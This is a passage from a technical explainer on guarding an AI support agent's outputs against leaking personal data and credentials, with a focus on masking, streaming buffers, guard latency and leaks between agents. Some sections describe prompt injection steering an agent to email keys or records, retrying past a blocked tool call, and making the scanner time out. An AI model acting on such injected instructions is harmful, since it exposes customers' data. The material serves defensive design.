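The checks in step 3 matter because a host that fills in placeholders wherever they occur can itself leak the data. The model doesn't have the customer's email address and so can't reveal it, but an attacker could still get the model to write "the customer's address is EMAIL_1" in an email to the attacker. If the host fills in placeholders in the body of the email as well as the recipient field, the attacker receives the address. The host should therefore restore a value only in the fields and tools that need it.

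Masking also stops the model from noticing useful details, such as a typo like "gmial.com" in an email address or a customer writing from a competitor's domain. The host can check for these in ordinary code, but someone has to think of each check in advance.

### SlotGuard

In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for agents that work with files and commands. They assume the provider runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives, and they trust the user's own computer. Their motivating case is a command that listed running programs. One line of the output contained an API key that nobody had typed into the conversation, and the agent's software added the output to the text it would send to the provider.

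SlotGuard treats names and credentials differently. For file paths, it replaces the identifying parts and keeps those that the model needs to plan its next step:

`/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`

becomes

`[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`

The result still has the form of a path, and the model can tell that it leads to a PDF in a legal folder. The numbers here are for readability. Internally, SlotGuard computes each identifier *u* from the type and the value:

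u = HMAC(k, type ‖ value)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, k is a new secret key generated for each session, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. A path therefore keeps the same identifier throughout a session and gets a different one in the next.

SlotGuard replaces each credential with a random string in the same format, including any prefix and length it keeps, and stores the real and fake keys together in its table. If the choice is truly random, the fake key reveals only the real key's format. Xia and Park prefer a fake key to a label such as API_KEY because a model may respond to the label as if the credential were missing, or copy it into a command that then fails. When a tool call needs the real key, SlotGuard inserts it on the user's computer and keeps it out of the text sent to the provider.

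SlotGuard removed all 20,814 sensitive characters that the unprotected test transcripts exposed in file paths and similar items. In 200 other sessions with 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard leaked none, while ordinary typed placeholders leaked 23.5%, all from 200 credentials that the test had split into pieces. SlotGuard caught these because it records the links between protected values and their fragments. Without that record, its fake keys also leaked 23.5%. Its advantage therefore depends on split credentials, which Xia and Park planted themselves and whose frequency in real sessions they did not measure.

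They then gave four models 200 tasks under each form of masking. Generic redaction used opaque labels. The typed placeholders, which followed the rules of the open-source tool VibeGuard, named a category but did not preserve the structure of a path.

| Tasks completed with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
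| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |

The gap between SlotGuard and VibeGuard probably comes from the structure that SlotGuard preserves. Reversibility doesn't explain it, because the host can restore both tools' placeholders. In a smaller test of 12 tasks on another model, success fell from 83.3% to 50.0% when SlotGuard stopped keeping the ends of paths. That is a difference of only four tasks, but it supports the same explanation.

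The 2.5% figure would be too pessimistic for the shop, because these tasks involve files in code repositories, where a wrong path makes the whole task fail. A support agent can explain a delivery delay well with {NAME} in the prompt. In another test, based on workplace tasks, Xia and Park measured only whether the model selected the right file, and SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95.0%.

SlotGuard can only replace what it detects. On 30 file names, its rules found 40% of the sensitive ones, and adding a small local model raised this to 100%. It failed to stop one of 24 difficult inputs, the path to the system administrator's private login key. Xia and Park did not test an attacker who tries to reconstruct hidden values from the surrounding text, and they state that SlotGuard cannot stop exfiltration through prompt injection.

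### Masking most data and blocking credentials

AWS recommends masking most types of sensitive data, so that the output stays useful, and blocking credentials and private keys, for which it considers masking insufficient. It doesn't explain why masking falls short there, but the argument seems to need these premises:

1. Most messages that contain personal data are still useful without the exact values.
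2. Outgoing messages hardly ever need to contain a credential.
3. A credential that the scanner only partly masks can do more harm than a partly masked name or address.
4. A credential in the output suggests that something has already gone wrong, which makes the rest of the message suspect.

The depot email supports the claim that masked messages remain useful, since the driver doesn't need the card number. But if a customer asks which address the shop has on file, a reply containing {ADDRESS} doesn't answer the question. The claim also depends on accurate detection. AWS warns that overly broad masks remove legitimate content and lead users to work around the filter. OpenAI dropped two patterns from its default list for a similar reason. One was meant to find people's names but matched any two capitalised words, such as "New York". The other matched any two consecutive words. Masking with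 these patterns damaged ordinary sentences, and a user who keeps receiving damaged text may switch to a tool with no filter.

False alarms are nevertheless a reason to mask rather than block. In the earlier estimate for a million outputs a day, the simple methods raised about eleven false alarms for each leak they found. If the shop blocked every flagged message, it would lose about eleven harmless messages for each leak it stopped. Masking would remove a number or a name from each harmless message, and many would still serve their purpose.

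Few outgoing messages need a credential, because the host can supply the key itself when it calls the courier's service. But coding agents come across keys in ordinary command output, and blocking every prompt that contained one would often stop the work. SlotGuard therefore masks credentials before they reach the model, which is compatible with AWS's rule for output. The shop could replace the courier's key with a fake in the prompt and still block any email that contains the real key.

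Masking can leave part of a multi-line key exposed. A pattern may match only the first line of a private key, and masking then lets the remaining lines through. Blocking withholds the whole key, but only if the scanner detects some part of it.

The last premise exposes a weakness in the rule. Suppose injected text has led the agent to send the courier guide to a stranger. Masking the key still gives the stranger the rest of the guide. The session also continues with the attacker's instruction in the prompt, so the next email might contain customer records.

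An agent whose email is blocked can try again. By default, OpenAI's library rejects a tool call that fails a check but lets the agent continue, so it can explain the problem to the user. The agent then has a record of the rejection, and if the injected instruction still influences it, it may try another tool or spell the key out in words. If the scanner caught 90% of attempts and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five got through would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real chance could be higher, because an agent that changes the wording each time may find a form the scanner doesn't cover.

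The shop therefore has to decide separately what to do with the message and what to do with the session. OpenAI's library has a setting that halts the agent when a tool check fails. Halting makes sense when the agent has tried to send a credential, at least until someone has found out why. But a false alarm would end a customer's conversation, so halting suits precise detections, such as a match with the fingerprint of the shop's own key. For data that the shop masks, AWS advises setting an alarm for unusually high detection rates, which can be a sign of injection or exfiltration.

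A rule based only on data type also ignores the recipient, so it would mask the customer's address even in an email to the courier and prevent the delivery. Most of the shop's exceptions to AWS's rule would probably be for recipients who need the data.

### Alerts and logs make new copies

An alert lets people respond to a leak but cannot stop it. The shop can cancel the API key if it leaks, and a bank can replace a card number. Once the depot has read about a hip operation, nobody can undo the disclosure, so an alert is less useful for health information than for keys.

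The record of a detection may also contain the sensitive value. If the operator has turned on Bedrock's log of model calls, it keeps the original request whatever action the guardrail took. When the guardrail masks a card number, the log still contains all sixteen digits, even though the model receives only "card {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}". The guardrail's trace also holds the original value, in a field named "match". AWS says this is deliberate, so that the application can use the detection in its own logic. An application that writes the trace to its own log makes another copy.

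Other products also create copies. OpenAI's check lists the matched values in its result object, and the example in its documentation shows a complete email address and social security number next to the masked text. Kong's gateway can call Model Armor, and Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes an option that adds the blocked prompt or response to the log entry. With that option on, a block keeps the card number from the recipient but puts it in a log, which may have more readers than the order database.

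An alert doesn't need to include the detected value. The detection fields in Cloudflare's logs identify the policy and detection rule that matched, the action and the direction. AWS recommends recording the type of data, the action and the destination. The shop could add a keyed hash of the value to show whether the same key had leaked twice without revealing it.

However, an investigator who has only the type and the destination can't tell whether a 16-digit number was a card number or a parcel number. The shop can store a reference to the original message and restrict who may open it. Similarly, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, employees need a special permission to view Model Armor's audit logs. For Bedrock, AWS offers a separate feature that masks sensitive data in logs, but operators have to set it up.

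### When the scanner fails

A scanner can time out, crash or become unreachable while a message is waiting. The system fails open if the host then releases the message unscanned, and fails closed if the host withholds it.

Google's integration fails open. When Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, the platform skips the scan and continues with the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. Some configuration mistakes do stop the request, such as specifying a template that doesn't exist in the region.

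OpenAI's library also fails open by default, in a mode it calls "fail-safe". If a check cannot run, the library returns the same value as when a check finds nothing. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as one example of such a failure, so a spelling mistake in the configuration could permanently disable a check while every message appeared to pass it. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

The default can depend on the connecting software as well as the scanner. LiteLLM, a gateway to many model providers, can also send text to Model Armor. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes the opposite default, in which a request fails if Model Armor returns an error.

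Failing open may cause few accidental leaks. Suppose the scanner is down for 0.1% of a million daily outputs, and 0.1% of outputs are sensitive. About 1,000 outputs go out unscanned, and on average one of them contains sensitive data. Failing closed would prevent that leak but also withhold 999 harmless messages. By comparison, the judge in the earlier estimate missed 74 leaks a day while working normally.

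This calculation doesn't apply if an attacker can cause the failure. Someone who finds that very long messages make the scanner time out can put the courier's key in one. The shop could make emails to outside addresses fail closed and let replies to a logged-in customer fail open. It could also run the patterns and fingerprints inside the host, so they still work when a remote judge is unreachable. Either way, the log should record "not scanned" separately.

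Data can also get past a scanner that is working normally. On Google's gateway for agent traffic, Model Armor scans only certain kinds of message. Google Cloud lists others that pass unscanned, including some streamed messages between agents. The integration also doesn't support screening uploaded documents such as PDFs. These gaps may be harder to notice than an outage, which produces errors.

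## Scanning a reply while it is being generated

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and most chat applications stream the reply, sending each piece to the user as it is generated. If the support agent's model produces 80 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes two seconds, but the customer can start reading almost at once. A scanner that waits for the whole reply makes the customer wait at least two seconds. Without that wait, as *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out, the customer receives parts of the reply before anything has checked them.

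The release boundary is the point after which the host cannot recall text. In the shop's case, text crosses it when the host sends it to the customer's browser. Before that, the host can hold the text it has received from the model's provider, scan it and change it. Afterwards, the website could still delete a card number from the screen, but the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot.

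Streaming mainly affects replies to people. The host cannot execute a tool call until it has all the arguments, so it can scan them together before sending anything.

### Scanning before or after release

Bedrock Guardrails offers two ways to scan a streamed reply, which AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes:

- In synchronous mode, the default, the filter holds one or more chunks of the reply, scans them and then sends them. This is an inline scan. Chunks arrive a little later, but the customer receives nothing unscanned.
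- In asynchronous mode, the filter sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. When a scan finds something, the filter blocks the chunks that follow.

AWS doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode. It gives no reason, but masking would come too late, because the digits of a card number have already been released by the time the scan finishes.

Blocking later chunks does little to protect a single card number, but it can limit a long leak. Suppose an injected instruction has led the agent to list 200 customers, and it generates 80 tokens a second, or about 320 characters at four characters per token. If a scan takes 0.3 seconds, the chunk with the first customer and about 96 more characters would get out before the scan could block the rest of the list.

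Other products offer a similar choice. According to NVIDIA, its NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks the complete reply by default and can check it in chunks of a configurable size when streaming is on. The blog post *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guardrails guide, which warns that in streaming mode "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". The post recommends holding back the whole reply where compliance is critical, although the user then has to wait for both the generation and the scan.

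Synchronous scanning can still miss sensitive data that is split between chunks. If one chunk ends with "card 5555 5555 55" and the next starts with "55 4444", neither contains the whole card number. AWS doesn't give the chunk size or explain whether a scan also covers the end of the previous chunk, so the shop should test this with a number split across two chunks.

### How much text to hold back

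To catch a match that spans chunks before sending any of it, the host has to hold back the end of the text until it knows that no match started there. If a pattern can match at most L characters, the host must hold back the last L − 1.

Suppose the host has received n characters and released all but the last L − 1. The last released character is then number n − L + 1. A match that is still incomplete will end at character n + 1 or later. If it included the released character, its length would be at least

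(n + 1) − (n − L + 1) + 1 = L + 1

which is longer than any match can be. Every character of an incomplete match is therefore still in the buffer. Holding only L − 2 characters would not be enough, because a match of exactly L characters could start at the last released character and end at the next one to arrive.

The scanner holds each character until the model has generated another L − 1 characters, so at s characters a second the delay is (L − 1) / s seconds.

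| Pattern | Maximum length | Characters held | Delay at 320 characters a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number with spaces | 19 | 18 | 0.06 seconds |
| API key | 40 | 39 | 0.12 seconds |
| Private key | 1,700 | 1,699 | 5.3 seconds |

The text on the customer's screen stays 0.12 seconds behind the model throughout the reply, and when the model finishes, the host scans and sends the characters it still holds. But the 160-token reply has only about 640 characters, so a 1,699-character window would hold all of it until the end. Scanning for private keys this way would in effect turn off streaming for most of the shop's replies.

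The gateway that Cisco AI Defense documents has a similar effect on short replies. When blocking is on, the gateway holds the text until it reaches 1,024 bytes or the reply ends, then scans it before sending any. After that, it scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. It would therefore scan the whole 640-character reply before sending it. In a longer reply, a 40-character key could fit between two later scans, so its protection depends on whether the gateway holds new text until the next scan. The scans during the stream use only patterns, because the gateway doesn't call its language-model judge for each chunk.

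*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) presents CanaryRAG, which uses a hold-back buffer to search for canaries, the planted marker values. CanaryRAG divides the output into buffers of up to L tokens, where L is at least the length of the longest canary. It joins each new buffer to the previous one, searches the pair, and releases the previous buffer only if it finds no canary. If the buffers are full, every canary fits inside some pair. This method needs only one search for every L tokens, but it delays the text longer. The last token of a buffer is held until L more tokens have been generated, and the first until 2L − 1 more have been.

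### Long secrets and patterns without a maximum length

No fixed window is large enough for a pattern that matches an opening marker, any amount of text on the same line, and a closing marker. Frost (2026) argues in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that the text between the markers can always be longer than the window, in which case the opening marker will have left the window before the closing one arrives.

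The host can avoid this problem if the start of a secret is distinctive enough to act on. *ADR-088*, a design record for software on the open-source web publishing system TYPO3, describes a buffer that masks credentials such as keys starting with "sk-". Whenever a chunk arrives, the software searches the accumulated text again and replaces each match with a marker. Once the pattern's minimum length has matched, the same marker replaces any further characters of the key. The window therefore has to cover only the opening and the minimum length, however long the whole key is. TYPO3 holds back 128 bytes, which delays the text by about 0.4 seconds at 320 characters a second. Part of a credential can still leak if its opening alone is longer than the window.

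TYPO3's buffer can mask text during the stream but can't block the reply, because a decision to deny it can't retract what the user has already received. An audit after the reply ends records any decision to deny it. Bedrock's asynchronous mode can block later chunks but can't mask earlier ones.

Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for another web publishing system, would hold text only between a start pattern and a stop pattern. To catch a private key, for example, the host could start holding text at the key's recognisable header line and wait for the footer. The guardrail would then release the held text, rewrite it or stop the reply. Most replies contain no such header, so they would hardly be delayed. The host would still need to hold a small window of text in case the header arrives in pieces, and a mistaken match on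 the start pattern could hold back the rest of the reply until it ends.

When the host knows the exact values it wants to protect, it can hold back even less text. In *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model lists all the personal information in the documents retrieved for a question. The system then compares the output with this list token by token. If the output matches the beginning of an entry, the system waits for more tokens before it accepts the text. If a whole entry appears, the system goes back to find where the leak began. In a streamed reply, however, it can only revise text that the host hasn't released.

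Comparing beginnings requires the actual values, because a fingerprint of a whole API key can't show whether five characters are the start of that key. The shop could instead store fingerprints of the key's opening characters, or check a fixed window of text for matches to the complete fingerprints.

### Withholding the chunk that completes a match

Frost's own monitor doesn't hold text back from earlier chunks. For each new chunk, the host follows these steps:

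1. It adds the chunk to the text received so far.
2. It checks whether the text now breaks a rule.
3. If so, it withholds the chunk and ends the reply. Otherwise, it releases the chunk.

Each of Frost's rules consists of two patterns, and a text breaks the rule when both match somewhere in it. As each chunk of text arrives, Frost's monitor updates a finite automaton, which records how far each possible match has progressed. The monitor can therefore recognise a match of any length without keeping or rereading the earlier text.

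The difficulty is that a match at the end of a chunk may disappear when the next chunk arrives. Frost illustrates this with a rule that looks for "color" and "shape" as whole words:

| New chunk | Text so far | Is "color" present? | Is "shape" present? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, provisionally | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
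| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, provisionally | Withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" counts as a whole word because the text ends there. The next chunk turns it into "colors", so the monitor must drop the match. The second "color" is followed by a space, so later chunks can't undo that match.

The monitor withholds "shape" even though the next letter might have been an "s". If "shapes" had arrived in one chunk, the monitor would have released it, so its decision can depend on where the text is split. A card pattern would have the same problem. The first 16 digits of a 20-digit parcel number could arrive at the end of a chunk and pass the Luhn check, causing the monitor to end the reply. Waiting for one more character would prevent this false alarm.

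Frost proves that, within a restricted pattern language, the monitor makes the same decisions as a full search after every chunk, for any text and any division into chunks. To test the software, Frost compared Python and TypeScript versions of the monitor with full searches in 101,653 cases and found no mismatches. Of these cases, 1,653 came from 37 known matches, each tested whole and divided at every possible point. The other 100,000 used generated texts with random divisions. The results are good evidence that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but the tests did not measure how much sensitive data the rules would find. Frost founded the company that develops the system, ran the tests there and reports no independent reproduction.

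Frost also measured the total time to scan 16,384 characters that contained no match:

| Characters per chunk | Frost's monitor | Full search after every chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With small chunks, the full search rereads the same text many times. With 64-character chunks, doubling the reply's length roughly doubled the monitor's time and quadrupled the full search's time. With 512-character chunks, the full search was faster than the monitor because Python's built-in pattern matcher is efficient and ran only 32 times.

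These differences would rarely matter to the shop. At 320 characters a second, a model takes about 51 seconds to produce 16,384 characters, so even the slowest result in the table adds only 1.5% to that time. With patterns, most of the delay comes from holding text back.

Frost's method avoids most of that delay, but it can let part of a card number through. If the number arrives in the chunks "5555 ", "5555 ", "5555 " and "4444", the monitor withholds the last chunk, but twelve of the sixteen digits have already been sent. The Luhn check narrows the 10,000 possible endings to 1,000. If an earlier message mentioned a refund to the card ending in 4444, the reader has the whole number. To withhold every digit, the host would have to combine the monitor with a hold-back buffer of 18 characters.

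### How much delay a trained guard adds

Patterns can't recognise the hip operation, so the shop may also want a trained model to check the reply, though each scan takes longer. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by scanning one chunk, about a sentence or clause, while the main model generates the next. A buffer collects each chunk, and the host releases it only after the trained model has checked it together with the reply so far.

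They compare three schedules using four quantities:

- N is the number of tokens in the reply.
- M is the number of chunks.
- D is the time the guard takes for one scan.
- v is the speed of the main model in tokens per second.

Generating the reply takes N / v. The total times are:

- one scan after the whole reply (post-hoc): N / v + D
- a pause for a scan after every chunk (blocking): N / v + M × D
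- scans that overlap with generation: N / v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

where Δ = max(0, D − (N / M) / v).

In the overlapped schedule, the main model takes (N / M) / v to generate the next chunk. If the guard finishes within that time, Δ is 0 and the scan adds no delay. Otherwise, Δ is the extra time the guard needs. The final D is for scanning the last chunk, because the main model has nothing left to generate during that scan.

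In Yu and colleagues' study, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one scan took 36 ms. At 80 tokens a second, generating that reply takes 2,000 ms, or 125 ms per chunk.

| Schedule | Added time | Total time | First text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, with the reply held | 36 ms | 2,036 ms | 2,036 ms |
| Blocking | 576 ms | 2,576 ms | 161 ms |
| Overlapped | 36 ms | 2,036 ms | 161 ms |

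The formulas give only the total time, so post-hoc and overlapped scanning look equally fast. The last column shows the advantage of overlapping, which lets the host send the first chunk after 125 + 36 ms.

Overlapping hides the intermediate scans as long as a chunk takes at least 36 ms to generate, which means speeds up to about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms, so Δ is 4.75 ms and the formula gives an added delay of 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 ms. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms, which corresponds to 14 intermediate delays instead of 15. The difference is too small to affect the comparison. All these figures are estimates from simulated replies, so they leave out network delays and waiting when many customers use the guard at once.

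SentGuard's text splitter suits some kinds of sensitive data better than others. It cuts at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, even in web addresses and decimals. A card number would normally stay in one chunk, and so would a private key, because its encoded text contains none of these characters. But the splitter would cut j.hill@example.com after "j." and again after "example.", so the host could release part of the address before the scanner had all of it.

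### Scanning while tokens go out

A host can also send tokens immediately while a guard checks them in parallel, as in Bedrock's asynchronous mode. How much text escapes then depends on the guard's speed relative to the main model's. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, express this as a ratio:

ρ = r / g

Here r is the time the guard takes for a decision and g is the average time the main model takes for a token. The number of further tokens that reach the user before the host can stop the reply is about

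max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. If ρ is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token, and no further token gets out. If it is between 1 and 2, one more token may.

Their guards took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision on a fast data-centre processor. Llama3-8B, a fairly small model, took 9.8 ms per token, so ρ ranged from 0.243 to 0.969. Llama3-70B took 99.2 ms per token, which gave ratios from 0.024 to 0.096. A guard can therefore keep up more easily with a larger main model. SentGuard's 36 ms scan beside Llama3-8B would give a ratio of about 3.7, long enough for the model to release three more tokens before the scan finished. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different setups and average speeds don't show when tokens arrive in bursts.

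The formula counts only tokens after the one that triggered the guard. If a scanner recognises an API key at the key's last token and the ratio is below 1, the customer receives the whole key and nothing after it. To withhold a key of k tokens, the host must hold back k + ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 tokens, where ρ is the ratio. With a 20-token key and a ratio of 3.7, that is 23 tokens, or about 0.23 seconds on Llama3-8B.

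In their tests on model output, Kavumba and colleagues also counted a reply as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. This reduces false alarms but lets out at least one more token, which the formula doesn't include.

Another approach is to put the guard inside the main model. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reads the main model's internal activations, so it needs no second large model. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the serving cost. The shop could use such a guard only if it ran the model itself or its provider offered one. To save time, PGuard can calculate a score only every ten tokens, which can delay detection by up to nine tokens. Alibaba considers this acceptable for risks that develop over a passage. But some models group digits in threes, so a sixteen-digit card number without spaces takes only six tokens and could pass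 between two scores.

### What carries over to personal data

These guards were built for harmful content, such as instructions for violence. Yu and colleagues' test data includes personal information as one of eight categories, but they don't report separate results for it. They also removed or masked names, addresses and account numbers that weren't essential to an example's label.

The timing formulas carry over because they depend only on how long a scan takes. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a median time of 13.7 to 28.3 ms to find and replace names and other personal identifiers, depending on the type of request. At that speed, the sixteen blocking scans in SentGuard's example would add 219 to 453 ms. Overlapped scans would add only the final scan's 14 to 28 ms, even at 320 tokens a second. A local language model that also rephrased the text took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. If the host ran it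 on every chunk, even overlapped scans would add about 25 to 39 seconds to the two-second reply.

*LLM-Redactor* measured complete requests to a model, but a ten-token chunk would need a different kind of scan. A scanner given only the chunk would lack the surrounding words that trained detectors such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter rely on. The scanner should therefore also receive the earlier text, although each scan may then take longer as the reply grows.

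SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, and PGuard flagged 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected within the first 10% of their tokens. These results don't apply to data leaks. A harmful reply is often recognizable from the start, for example because it agrees to a dangerous request, but a reply about a late parcel may be harmless until a card number appears in its last sentence.

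Kavumba and colleagues' largest guard intervened on time in 92.6% of unsafe replies, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. But they counted an intervention as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harmful content began. In a sentence like "Mrs Hill paid with card 5555 5555 5555 4444 and needs two minutes to reach the door", the whole card number would appear well before the end. Their guard also tries to predict how a reply will continue, which might work for personal data when a phrase such as "your card number is" comes first. The host could start holding back text based on that prediction, so a wrong one would cause only a short delay.

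Repeated false alarms are probably a problem for trained scanners too. If a guard checks sixteen versions of a growing reply, with a false-positive rate of 0.2% per scan, about 3.2% of harmless replies would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because the scans cover much of the same text. Incomplete text can also confuse a model trained on complete text. In Yu and colleagues' tests on their own data set, WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% on complete replies, but when it scanned them sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45.15% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard, which they trained on partial replies, wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe replies across five data sets.

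*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to the shop's problem because it targets secrets such as credentials. A model needs several tokens to write out a credential, so the early ones may reveal that one is coming. PRISM calculates a risk score for each token from signals available during generation, then allows the output, masks it or stops it before the token enters the agents' shared context. After generation, it also compares the output with fingerprints of protected text. To judge such a scanner, the shop would need to know how many characters of each secret were released, as well as how many secrets the scanner detected. A scanner that stopped every card number after the twelfth digit would have perfect recall but leave an attacker only 1,000 numbers to try.

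## Tool calls and messages between agents

Before the support agent replies to the customer, it may have searched the order database, emailed the depot and added several entries to a log. A scanner that checks only the reply misses all of these outputs. There are even more outputs if the shop divides the work between a coordinator, which deals with the customer and reads her order, and a delivery agent, which deals with couriers. The coordinator has to message the delivery agent to arrange the longer wait at the door. If it copies the whole order record into that message, it also sends the delivery agent the customer's card number.

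### Who can read each channel

In AgentLeak, their benchmark of leaks in multi-agent systems, El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels. In the shop they would have these readers:

| Channel | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" | The customer |
| Messages between agents | The coordinator's instructions to the delivery agent | The receiving agent, whoever runs it and its model provider |
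| Tool arguments | The email to the depot | The company that runs the tool, and the depot |
| Tool results | The order record | The agent that made the call and its model provider |
| Shared memory | A note about the customer | Every agent with access to the store |
| Logs | Full prompts and the model's reasoning | Engineers, support staff and any outside monitoring company |
| Files | A spreadsheet of late deliveries | Everyone with access to the folder, now or later |

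Tool arguments can have more readers than the table shows. In *ToolMinimize*, a study of what agents send to tools, Li and Xu (2026) also consider proxies that decrypt traffic in transit and companies that combine data from several tools into a profile of the user.

### AgentLeak's channel rates

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario includes a private record. The records have a median of 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs about three. For example, an agent that schedules an appointment needs the patient's name and preferences, but not the diagnosis. AgentLeak counts it as a leak if a field the task doesn't need appears in a channel, either verbatim or paraphrased.

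El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This gave 4,979 usable traces (records of complete runs).

| Channel | Share of traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final reply, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final reply, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
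| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

With two agents, the reply leaked data less often, although the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain some of the difference. Most of the leaks were in the messages between the agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues explain that agents tend to pass on the full context of a task when they delegate it.

In 2,076 traces (41.7% of the total), the reply was clean but an internal channel leaked. The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that a check of the reply would miss, which understates the problem. Only 68.9% of traces leaked at all, so such a check would miss about 60% (41.7 / 68.9) of the traces that leaked. A perfect scanner on the messages would have found nearly all of them, since no trace leaked through memory alone.

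The five models date from 2024, and the runs took place between October 2025 and January 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Rates also varied widely among these five, from 3.3% of replies and 28.1% of message channels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 47.5% of replies and 96.2% of message channels for Mistral Large. But every model leaked more often in messages than in replies, which suggests that the difference comes from delegation rather than one model's training.

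Attacks don't explain the rates either. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, the message rate was 28% to 35%. The tasks or the software probably account for the difference. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to the absence of attacks, but the 69.3% rate was also measured without attacks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reran 485 of the scenarios with different arrangements of agents and found that the choice of framework alone could change leakage by a factor of 150. The shop would therefore have to measure leakage in its own system.

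El Yagoubi and colleagues tested tool arguments and logs on a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs contained such data even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool arguments and 85% for logs. The log rate was higher because the model sometimes included a detail in its reasoning but not in the tool call.

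### Defences on the reply and inside the system

El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared defences on a small set of scenarios without attackers, which they chose because the tasks invite disclosure:

| Defence | Leaks in the final reply | Leaks in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
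| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The output sanitiser nearly eliminated leaks in the reply but had no effect on leaks inside the system, because it processes only the reply. An operator who tested only the replies would conclude that it had solved the problem. The privacy instruction reached the agents but reduced internal leaks by only two percentage points.

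They then built an interceptor that applied the same kind of masking to messages and memory writes. It masked every protected field that the scenario didn't allow in that channel. On 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That is about six fewer internal leaks for each additional failed task. The size of the drop in task success is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 8.2 percentage points). Most of the failures were in tasks where one agent legitimately needed the other's data.

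For each scenario, the interceptor also had a list of the protected fields and the channels that allowed them. For its own scanner, the shop would have to write such a list for every task its agents perform.

### Exposure or leak

One objection to these figures is that a message between two of the shop's own agents doesn't give the data to anyone new. Both agents may run on the same computer and send their prompts to the same model provider. On this view, the card number in the coordinator's message is an exposure, and it becomes a leak only if someone outside gets it.

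El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from an increase in risk and from an actual loss of confidentiality. AgentLeak mainly measures breaches of policy, and they don't claim that every internal leak is a breach in the usual sense. They defend the measure by citing data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should use and share only the personal data a purpose requires. They argue that unnecessary sharing among trusted agents may violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even if no outsider reads the data. Such sharing also leaves more copies that a compromised agent could send out or a log could preserve.

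The reply is a convincing reason to limit internal sharing, but the 41.7% still isn't a breach rate. How much an internal message matters to the shop depends on who can read it. If another company runs the delivery agent, the message has left the shop, and the shop should scan it as it would an email. If the shop runs both agents, the log is probably the larger concern, because more people can read it and it lasts longer than the task.

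### Adding the missing scan on Amazon Bedrock

AWS advises filtering every output path, partly because attackers don't consistently target the user-facing reply. But its filter for Bedrock skips tool arguments and tool results. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the filter doesn't mask it.

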